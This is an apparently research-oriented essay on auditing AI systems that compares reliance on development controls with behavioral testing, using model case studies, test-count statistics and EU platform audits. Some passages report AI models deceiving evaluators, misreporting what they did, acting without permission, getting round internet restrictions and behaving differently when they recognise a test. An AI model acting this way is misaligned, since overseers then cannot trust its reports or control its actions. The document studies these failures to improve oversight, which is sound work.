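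The testers' doubts are harder to weigh. A few days after the rollback, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override them (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later agreed that it had made the wrong decision. But the doubts were vague, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. An auditor who saw such a note in the file for every release might reasonably treat it as routine. OpenAI has since said that it will formally treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements look good.

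OpenAI had also expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so an outside auditor relying on release notes would have had little reason to retest.

### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in 2025, reports that early versions of the model obeyed harmful system prompts. In simulations, they tried to buy fentanyl and stolen identities, and gave detailed advice on making explosives. In one test, the system prompt told the model to run a medical advice app that sold sham products, and the early versions complied in almost every case.

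While investigating misbehavior that staff had seen in the model, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. The planned control was sound, but nobody had carried it out, and the misbehavior was the first sign of the omission.

An auditor could have found this fault from records alone, by comparing the list of datasets the developer planned to use with the list in the training log and noticing the missing entry. Among these cases, it is the best example of a fault that process evidence could have caught sooner and more cheaply than testing did.

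Anthropic does not think the omission was the sole cause, however. It needed several different changes to its training before the behavior became very rare. An auditor who found the omission and closed the matter once the dataset was restored would have been wrong, because only tests of the retrained model could show that the problem remained.

Apollo Research had tested an early, unreleased version for Anthropic. It reported more strategic deception than in any advanced model it had previously studied, and advised against using that version even inside the company. Based on its own tests with similar scenarios, Anthropic believes the final model is roughly in line with other models on deception. It has no results from Apollo's tests on the final model.

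The same system card describes a second data problem. Early versions of the model sometimes claimed to have instructions from "Jones Foods", an invented chicken company from one of Anthropic's earlier experiments. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment, which had entered the pre-training data without the prompts that explained the fictional setting. Extra training removed most of the behavior.

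An inventory of sources might have listed these transcripts, but a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to remove published safety research. Anthropic now puts a machine-readable marker in transcripts it releases so that developers can filter them out. It also had to stop relying on tests related to the experiment when evaluating this model, because the training data had in effect included them.

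### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explaining the decision. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

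Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the unauthorized actions. As with GPT-4o, progress on one goal had made something else worse, but this time OpenAI had tests that covered the side effect and acted on the results.

A release gate that has stopped a release gives an auditor much better evidence than one that has only ever passed versions. This gate stopped a planned OpenAI launch shortly before the company's developer conference. But three days earlier, OpenAI had reported that an agent based on another model had got around its internet restrictions during training, and the company had halted much of its work with its most capable models. The gate might be less strict under more ordinary conditions.

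Process evidence would have shown an auditor that the gate worked, but not whether its standard was right. OpenAI later released the GPT-6.2 models. According to their system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1, though the tests may have measured different things. An auditor would need the pass marks and the scores for both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 to know whether the models had improved or the standard had changed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes any gate's results harder to interpret.

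### Whether better controls would have caught these faults

A defender of process audits can point out that most of these faults came through gaps that a competent reviewer would have criticised. Such a reviewer would have objected to training a model on thousands of insecure programs, grading code with tests that the code can switch off, or launching a product without testing for something the developer's own policy forbids. Financial auditors who find one bad control do more testing, but they don't give up on controls altogether. Research on remedies also supports the defender's case. Stopping training early, checking data for cheats and using tasks that resist cheating all reduced the problems they targeted, though a developer has to keep testing the model to know when to stop training.

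This reply is strongest for the missing dataset and the missing sycophancy test, where the developer didn't follow its own plans or policies. It is weaker for subliminal learning, where the filter met its standard but the standard was wrong. Before 2025, an auditor would have had no reason to ask which base model had produced a set of numbers. Likewise, Anthropic began marking its transcripts only after a model had repeated them.

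These cases don't show how often good records accompany a badly behaved model, because researchers publish the surprising results and companies explain the failures that users or journalists have noticed. Seven of the 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed no measurable harm outside coding. To estimate control risk for a data filter or a training procedure, an auditor would need a count of all the runs, including the many in which nothing went wrong, and no developer has published one.

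## How many behavioral tests a claim needs, and how far controls can lower the number

Even if a developer published the records needed to estimate control risk, the estimate would be useful only to the extent that it reduced the testing needed. The pharmacy developer's claim of fewer than 1 unsafe conversation in 1,000 is precise enough for us to calculate that reduction.

### The number of clean tests

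If an assistant gives unsafe advice in a share p of conversations, it gets through any one of them safely with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent conversations without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. As with the invoices, an assistant that breaks the claim should do this no more often than the detection risk allows:

(1 − p)^n ≤ detection risk

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(1 − p)

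where ln is the natural logarithm. With p = 0.001 and a detection risk of 5%, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 conversations without a single unsafe answer. A handy approximation at 5% is 3 divided by p.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in a set. Kaur does not dismiss such sets. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and the public set AdvBench has 520.

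The audit risk formula shows how much good controls would reduce the behavioral testing needed. If inherent risk is 100% and the target audit risk is 5%, the acceptable detection risk is 5% divided by the control risk.

| Control risk | Detection risk | Clean tests for 1 in 1,000 | Clean tests for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance) | 5% | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 10% | 2,302 | 2.3 million |
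| 30% | 16.7% | 1,791 | 1.8 million |
| 10% | 50% | 693 | 690,000 |
| 6.75% | 74% | 300 | 300,000 |

If a pharmacist takes five minutes to grade a conversation, the full test takes about 250 hours, and a control risk of 30% saves about 100 of them. Cutting the tests tenfold requires a control risk below about 7%, which means the controls would have to stop at least 93 of every 100 versions that would otherwise break the claim. A stricter opinion requires even better controls. At an audit risk of 1%, the full test takes 4,603 conversations, and cutting that number tenfold requires a control risk below 1.6%.

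Even the larger numbers in the table are minimums, because they assume that a good assistant never fails. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations, ten times better than its developer claims, would pass 2,995 tests without a failure only 74% of the time. One that fails once in 2,000 would do so 22% of the time. An auditor who allows one failure needs about 4,740 conversations, and the 1-in-10,000 assistant then passes 92% of the time. The auditor has to decide how many failures to allow before seeing any results.

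The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor writes 300 questions and has a program reword each one ten ways. If the assistant always answers all ten rewordings of a question the same way, the 3,000 conversations count as only 300 tests, and an assistant that breaks the claim would pass 74% of the time. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

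Imperfect grading also raises the number. If an automated judge catches only 80% of unsafe answers, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will look like 0.8 in 1,000, and the auditor needs 3,744 clean conversations. The judge may still save work, because pharmacists would have to read only the answers it flags. But the 80% is an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a method that measures the judge's errors on a small set of human-graded answers and tightens the pass mark to allow for uncertainty in that measurement.

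### Testing the model and its filter separately

An output filter can reduce the number of tests by more than the table suggests. If the model writes unsafe advice in a share r of conversations and the filter misses a share m of those answers, unsafe advice reaches the customer in r × m of conversations. When both shares are about 1 in 32, the product is about 1 in 1,000, and a rate of 1 in 32 takes far fewer tests to check than a rate of 1 in 1,000.

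Suppose the auditor runs 47 conversations with the filter off and finds no unsafe answer, then gives the filter 47 unsafe answers, all of which it blocks. An assistant that did not meet the claim would produce both results less than 5% of the time. The auditor has run 94 tests instead of 2,995. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies a similar approach for AI agents, which may have to pass several milestones before they cause harm. It finds that when the risk is rare, the most efficient audit splits its tests equally among the milestones that matter.

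The calculation holds only if the 47 unsafe answers resemble the ones this model would give its customers. If the model wrote no unsafe answers in 47 conversations, the auditor has no examples from it to use. If it writes one in every 100 conversations, collecting 47 would take about 4,700 conversations. The auditor will probably have to invent unsafe answers or borrow them from older versions, and the filter may catch those more easily than the model's own mistakes. This is more likely if the filter was built from the same model as the assistant.

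With this method, most of the reduction in behavioral tests comes from testing the control on real outputs. Records showing that the developer had installed and approved the filter would not provide a value for m.

### Process evidence as a starting probability

Bayesian statistics offers another way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The auditor starts with a probability, q, that the assistant breaks the claim, and updates it after each test. Good process evidence lowers q. Suppose for simplicity that a bad assistant fails exactly once in 1,000 conversations and a good one never fails. After n clean tests, the probability that the assistant is bad is

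q(1 − p)^n ÷ [q(1 − p)^n + (1 − q)]

The numerator is the chance that the assistant is bad and passes anyway. The denominator adds the chance that it is good. The table compares the number of clean tests needed to bring the result down to 5% with the number the audit risk formula gives when inherent risk times control risk equals q.

| Starting probability q | Clean tests, audit risk formula | Clean tests, Bayesian updating |
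|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,889 | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,302 | 2,943 |
| 30% | 1,791 | 2,097 |
| 10% | 693 | 747 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

The numbers differ because Bayesian updating limits the chance that a clean opinion is wrong, while the formula's 5%, as Kinney pointed out, is a different probability. With q at 30%, 1,791 clean conversations meet the formula's target but leave a 6.7% chance that the assistant is bad. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 306 more.

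The gap widens as the process evidence gets worse. An auditor who thinks a developer's assistant is 90% likely to violate its claim needs 5,140 clean tests, while one who ignores controls needs 2,995. Process evidence can therefore raise the number of tests needed as well as lower it, which proposals for relying on controls seldom mention.

### Where the starting probability could come from

A developer's track record is the most obvious source. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what such a record supports. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and the assessor had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is

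(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If the pharmacy developer had released eight versions that all met the claim, the estimated chance that the ninth would also meet it would be 9/10. That puts q at 10%, and the ninth version would need 747 clean tests. After 18 good versions, q would be 5% and the nineteenth would need no tests.

However, someone has to establish that the earlier versions were good. Testing eight versions with 2,943 conversations each would take more than 23,000 conversations and still leave a small doubt about each version. The number of tests needed would therefore fall only after years of thorough testing, or after long use monitored closely enough to reveal unsafe advice.

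The rule also assumes that each new version resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products or two development processes are. Similarity is at least as hard to measure for AI models. In the experiments with insecure code, two training runs that differed only in their random settings began to cause harm at different points.

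Without a track record, the auditor might rely on the quality of the developer's practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found little hard evidence that recommended practices make software more reliable. They also argued that because good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, it supports a probability that the software has none, but does not directly support a claim that failures are rarer than some stated rate. That reasoning suits a small program that might have no faults. Nobody expects a language model never to give unsafe advice, so for the pharmacy assistant the auditor would need to know how often developers with similar practices have achieved failure rates below 1 in 1,000. Those data would have to come from behavioral tests of many assistants.

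### Conservative estimates and autonomous vehicles

An auditor with weak grounds for a starting probability can choose the least favorable one consistent with what they know. Software reliability researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars.

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used the clean-test calculation to estimate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues instead supposed that the assessor began with some confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. The fleet needed only 69 million miles if that initial confidence was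 90%, but 476 million if it was 10%.

A starting probability of 10% that the system is bad cuts the testing to about a quarter in both cases, from 275 million miles to 69 million for driving and from 2,995 conversations to 747 for the pharmacy. The method assumes the worst case, that a bad system's failure rate is just above the claimed limit, because testing is least likely to catch such a system. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this approach to derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in the future.

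Zhao and colleagues' main candidate for justifying 90% confidence is a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers could verify it by conventional means because it need not use machine learning. The equivalent in the pharmacy assistant would be the programmed rule that blocks any dose above the legal maximum. An auditor can read that rule and check it exhaustively, but it does nothing about a missing referral. Confidence in the rule should therefore lower the number of tests needed for excessive doses, but not for other failures.

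The advantage of a strong starting belief can disappear when failures occur. In one example with 43 fatalities, the conservative method required 79 billion miles to support the claim that a system drives slightly better than humans, compared with about 5 billion under the classical method.

Updates can require more testing. Suppose the first version of the car has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality and the company releases a second. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. By the same calculation, if the old version of the pharmacy assistant passed 747 tests without a failure, the new one needs about 200 tests at 99% and about 1,900 at 80%. A developer that ships a version every few weeks would need very good evidence that its updates don't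 make the system worse, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that developers can be wrong about that even after their usual checks.

### Failures that the tests cannot detect

All these calculations assume that a bad assistant fails as often in testing as it does with customers. Suppose the auditor's tests never bring out the unsafe advice in 20% of bad assistants. If q is 30%, there is then a 6% chance that an assistant is bad but passes every test.

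| Clean tests | Chance the assistant is bad, no blind spot | Chance the assistant is bad, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| 3,000 | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 7.9% |

The last column levels off at 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.70), or 7.9%, and more tests of the same kind will not lower that limit. To reach 5%, the auditor would have to shrink the blind spot to about 12% of bad assistants, or start with q below about 21%.

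Process evidence can therefore help where extra tests cannot, provided it covers failures that the tests miss. For example, an auditor who found transcripts from an old experiment in the training data could ask about problems that no test question had covered. If the controls miss the same failures as the tests, the chance of a bad assistant would still be 7.9% even if the records ruled out every failure the tests could catch.

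Statisticians can estimate part of what testing has missed, though nobody can count it directly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that the next conversation will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. It builds on an old method for estimating how many animal species a survey has missed, which uses the number of species seen exactly once. If five types of unsafe advice each appeared exactly once in 2,000 test conversations, the simple version of the method would put the chance of a new type in the next conversation at about 5 in 2,000, or 1 in 400.

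The newer method also lets the developer look at the result after every test and stop when the bound is low enough. An ordinary confidence calculation loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops when the result looks favorable. In trials on records of real coding agents, the newer method gave tighter bounds than the simple one. The bounds hold only for the population of conversations that the tester samples, or for a population that differs from it in a known way. If the test set contains no parents asking about infants, the method cannot estimate how the assistant would answer them.

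Use can also change after the audit. A sample of conversations from July would include few questions about children's cold remedies, which the assistant might be answering all day in December. The pharmacy chain might also move the assistant to a new country, with different brand names and different limits on what it can sell without a prescription. The car example has the same problem, and Zhao and colleagues use the same equations for a move to a new city as for a new version. Fresh samples of real conversations are the best solution because they reflect how customers currently use the assistant, but the auditor can only collect them after the change has happened.

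### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish evaluations from real use. They showed each model 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each one came from. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means that the model rated every evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than every transcript from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. In all three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

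This measures ability under direct questioning. It does not show that a model in an ordinary test would consider whether the conversation was real, or act on the answer. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Other evidence concerns what happens without a prompt. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signals consistent with recognising a test in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. It also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behavior. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open models in which adding or removing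 stated awareness of a test had at most small effects on the answers.

The size of the effect probably depends on the behavior. An averaged score cannot reveal it, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two hypothetical models. One behaves well in every test-like setting and badly in every realistic one, and the other behaves well half the time in both. Their average scores are identical on an equal mix of settings, so the auditor has to run the same tasks in both kinds of setting and compare the results.

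Some claims hold up better than others when a model may know it is being tested. If a model demonstrates a dangerous capability in a test, it has that capability whether or not it knew about the test. A claim that failures are rare holds up if the test conditions make failure more likely than real use does, for example because the scripted customers are more persistent than real ones. Claims about behavior that a model has a reason to hide, such as deception, are the most vulnerable. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but the tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so the true rate is 25%.

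An AI pharmacy assistant has less reason to behave differently when tested, though it might add warnings and referrals when a question looks like a test. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because a model can recognise the style of a question it has never seen. Disguising the tests as ordinary customer questions should help, and grading real conversations avoids the problem, at least when measuring the failure rate after launch.

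### Harder tests

An auditor can also reduce the number of tests without relying on controls, by making each test more informative. Kaur measures how informative a test is by comparing how often it draws a harmful answer from an unsafe system and from an acceptable one. For example, an unsafe system might fail on 1 in 1,000 ordinary test prompts and an acceptable one half as often. If a team of skilled attackers succeeded 90% of the time against the unsafe system and 10% of the time against the acceptable one, a single failed attack would be as much evidence that a system is acceptable as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that drew no harmful answer.

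An attack that succeeds against 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable systems provides no evidence about which kind the auditor is testing, so a high success rate does not make a test good. The auditor has to know how acceptable systems fare against the same attack, and for most attacks nobody has measured this. A harder test also no longer samples ordinary use. If the pharmacy assistant resisted a team of pharmacists trying to trick it, the auditor would have good evidence about its robustness but no estimate of how often it misleads a customer who asks a simple question.

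### Very rare failures

For a failure rate of 1 in a million, the clean-test calculation gives about 3 million tests, or roughly 250,000 hours of a pharmacist's time. Engineers argued about the same problem with aircraft software in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted failure rates around one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a tester would wait about 10 billion hours, more than a million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

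Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Chat assistants come close to this exception, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each output is correct, and for the pharmacy assistant, that accounts for nearly all the cost. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main remaining doubt was whether the test equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted.

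Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the limit in Bayesian terms. For someone with no prior opinion, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours must more or less believe from the start that the system is that good. They also found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

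Both sides of the dispute about AI audits can use this result. Supporters of process audits can say that auditors have no feasible alternative for the worst harms. Part of their case comes from Kaur, who calculates that for any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result on up to 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that a harm occurs at that rate rather than at half of it. For harms this rare, Kaur wants certification to rest on other evidence. Supporters of outcome-centred audits can answer that a lack of good tests does not make development records more informative. Aviation regulators had responded to the difficulty of testing by certifying software on its development practices, and Littlewood and Strigini objected that this gave far less assurance than was needed.

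For the ordinary claim of 1 in 1,000, the two sides can use the same equation and still reach different numbers. A process-centred auditor who puts q at 10% asks for 747 conversations, and an outcome-centred auditor who sees no basis for any figure below 50% asks for 2,943. They disagree about how often developers with good records have produced bad assistants, and behavioral tests of a large group of assistants from such developers could settle that question.

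When neither testing nor records can show that a system meets the required failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing its surroundings so that nobody has to depend on the system meeting that rate. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow assessors to assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. Similarly, the pharmacy developer could send every question about an infant's dose to a pharmacist, so the assistant's own failure rate would matter in fewer conversations.

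## How auditors of online platforms have examined algorithms

Auditors have already relied on controls over machine-learning systems, and EU law requires platforms to publish the results. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), any online platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the Act. They include YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, which use machine learning to recommend posts, select advertisements and find illegal content. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors assessed the first 19 services against 178 obligations, and the platforms published the reports in November and December 2024.

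Some of the obligations concern paperwork, such as naming a contact point for regulators. Others concern what an algorithm does, such as the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or other traits. For the obligations about algorithms, the auditors had to decide how far to trust the platform's controls and how much to test the algorithm.

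### The Commission's audit rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires these auditors to reach reasonable assurance on every obligation. Before starting their procedures, they must assess the audit risk for each obligation, using the same three components as financial auditors.

Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks an obligation because of what the obligation requires, how the service works, or who uses it and in what circumstances. Control risk is the risk that the platform's internal controls do not prevent, or detect and correct, a misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a relevant misstatement. Under these rules, the test environment the platform provides can also contain a misstatement, so giving the auditor a copy of the system that performs better than the real one would count as a misstatement.

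In a financial audit, all three risks concern the same error, such as an inflated invoice. In these platform audits, inherent risk concerns a breach of the law, while the other two concern false information. If the platform declares that it complies, all three concern the same error again, because any breach makes the declaration false. Google's managers signed such a declaration for YouTube's audit.

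The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties of their own, extend reliance on controls to learned systems. Under recital 25, when a platform uses a large language model for chat or recommendations, the auditor should first assess whether the platform's controls are appropriate, then take their robustness into account when choosing tests. Auditors should combine several methods, especially when the controls are weak or incomplete, and the methods should include tests of the system. The recital does not state how much strong controls would reduce the testing needed.

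Under recitals 27 to 30, auditors should assess the platform's controls, perform substantive procedures on its compliance, and in certain cases run tests. They should take particular care with algorithms, which can be controls, such as a program that removes illegal posts, or the subject of an obligation, such as a recommender system. They can read the logs and observe how the platform designs and monitors its algorithms. Under recital 30, they should also test algorithms, for example by reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment, or trying to make the live system fail.

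Article 10 sets a lower binding minimum. For every obligation, the auditor must test the platform's controls and perform "substantive analytical procedures", which means assessing information to infer whether the platform complies. The auditor must test compliance with the obligation itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. Doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, outside evidence such as Commission guidance, or events during the audit.

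This resembles the minimum for financial auditors, but a platform auditor can meet it by analysing documents and logs, without giving the algorithm any input.

Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample without interference from the platform, justifies the sample size in the report, and takes account of changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors. Personalisation matters, according to Recital 33, because an algorithm that treats people differently can work well for one group and badly for another. The auditor should therefore sample from each group or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

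The auditor then rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

### Four audits from the first round

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four of the first reports. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The researchers chose three parts of the DSA that an auditor cannot verify from documents alone: users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors based on profiling, and advertising that targets people by sensitive data such as health or political opinions. The table gives the main evidence they found for each.

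| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the systems during the year |
| No profiled advertising to minors | Examined the model that infers age and reported "reasonable accuracy", with no figure | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the protection of minors, because of a Commission investigation |
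| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for the data they used | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with forbidden keywords |

The checks on advertising examined rules instead of results, which limits what they can find. An advertiser could reach mostly diabetics by combining permitted interests, even if the list of permitted targeting options excludes "diabetes". Neither EY's check of the list nor KPMG's keyword test would detect this.

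According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it lacked evidence, while claims with little support passed. YouTube received a positive conclusion based partly on EY's statement about its age model, with no published accuracy figure. Meta also passed after defining "reasonable certainty" about a user's age as the age the user had entered.

The pattern comes from 12 comparisons and two audit firms, and KPMG's caution about TikTok could be one firm's habit. Auditors are also right to withhold a positive conclusion when they lack enough evidence. But superficial work may leave gaps undetected, because an auditor who checks only that a setting exists is unlikely to discover how it worked six months earlier.

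The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, so confidential annexes may describe more testing. They could not check whether the auditors had done what they reported or ask the auditors for their reasons. They also acknowledge that, as specialists in EU law and algorithmic audits, they may emphasise technical gaps that the auditors would judge differently.

### EY's report on YouTube

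EY's audit included more behavioral testing than this comparison suggests. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) describes three strategies for each obligation: "controls reliance", substantive procedures only, or a combination of the two. Where YouTube's controls closely matched an obligation, EY could test those controls and do little more than ask questions about the result.

The choice affected sample sizes. When EY relied on evidence from several controls, or from controls and substantive procedures together, it checked as few as 25 cases from a large population. When it tested only one control or relied on substantive procedures alone, it expanded the sample, for example to 60, or did additional work.

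EY generally treated an error rate above 5% as material. If exactly 5% of cases were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 28% of the time. The larger sample would therefore meet a 5% audit risk target by itself. The smaller one would meet it only if EY's other evidence would reveal at least 82% of material failures. Even the larger sample would be far too small to test the pharmacy assistant, whose developer claims a failure rate one-fiftieth of EY's threshold.

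EY relied on more than controls for the three obligations in the comparison, adding substantive procedures after the planning stage as it learned more about the systems. It switched off profiling and compared the recommendations before and after. It created a test account for a self-declared minor in the EU and checked that YouTube blocked mature content and showed suitable advertisements. It also searched YouTube's logs for all advertising requests over a set period that involved users who had declared an age under 18 or whom the age model had classed as minors, and found no advertisements based on profiling.

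The log search is the strongest evidence of the three because it covers real users, not just a test account. Solarova and colleagues do not mention it. But both the search and the test account cover only users YouTube already treats as minors, so they would miss a 14-year-old whom the age model mistook for an adult. The DSA bans profiled advertising only where the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, so EY may have tested everything the law requires. A parent would still want to know how often the model is wrong, but the public report gives no error rate, although EY inspected a dashboard that tracked the model's accuracy.

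EY's conclusion about YouTube's measures against risk is harder to defend. The DSA requires platforms to put effective measures in place against the serious risks they identify, such as harm to minors. When the audit period ended, YouTube had not finished validating any of the new measures it had planned after its first risk assessment. EY marked the questions of whether the measures were effective and whether they respected users' rights as not applicable, then gave a positive conclusion based on how YouTube had chosen and planned the measures. Someone who read only the summary could easily think that EY had found the measures effective.

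EY also stated that it gave no "opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn, and calls this a white flag. That may be too harsh, because EY still gave conclusions on specific obligations involving algorithms, and an auditor can reasonably vouch for one claim about a system without vouching for all of it. But a reader cannot treat a positive conclusion as evidence that YouTube's recommendations are safe.

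### Vague duties and changing systems

The auditors had difficulty applying the DSA, which requires platforms to explain their recommender systems in "plain and intelligible language" and to make the controls "directly and easily accessible", but defines neither phrase. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that platforms defined them differently. Pinterest took "easily accessible" to mean that the option first appeared as a pop-up and was one click away, while Snap required only that all users have the tools, so a menu could pass under Snap's definition and fail under Pinterest's.

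The Commission's rules encourage this, because auditors must base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to monitor itself. EY added that its professional standards prohibit auditors from developing their own criteria. If a platform's definition was inadequate, EY could conclude that the platform had not met the obligation or that there were no suitable criteria for judging compliance. It could also accept a definition and recommend improvements. EY's contract with Meta for the Facebook audit ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

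Holznagel argues that auditors have read the rules too narrowly. A platform's benchmarks can supply the measurements, but the law is still the standard, and an auditor who adopts the platform's reading of the law only checks whether the platform follows its own interpretation. His example is the DSA's requirement for a recommendation option without profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save users' choice of this option. EY's reports did not mention this, although an auditor could have checked by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it the next day.

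Constant changes to algorithms are a harder problem. KPMG reported that it could not gather enough evidence about every change to TikTok's recommender systems. Even with a stable system, EY would have had trouble covering its whole audit period for YouTube. The period began on August 28, 2023, but the Commission published its audit rules on February 2, 2024, and EY began collecting evidence on February 20, when more than half of the period had passed. EY could test what YouTube did in the spring, but for the previous autumn it had to depend on code, documentation, controls over program changes, dashboards, and managers' statements that nothing important had changed.

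Financial auditors make the same inference when they rely on an earlier test of an unchanged program. The inference is weaker for a recommender system, which can learn from new data every day. Its code and access rights could stay the same all year while its recommendations changed. EY checked that YouTube's own measures of performance had stayed within set limits, but an algorithm can keep users watching as much as before while recommending different videos.

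### Obligations under investigation

The Commission has opened investigations into several platforms, and its findings could show whether auditors were right when they found a platform compliant. So far the findings have shown little about this, because auditors often declined to judge the obligations under investigation. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook, including rules on reporting illegal content, appeals, manipulative design and researchers' access to data. KPMG reached no conclusion on six for TikTok. EY explained that it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion because the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence.

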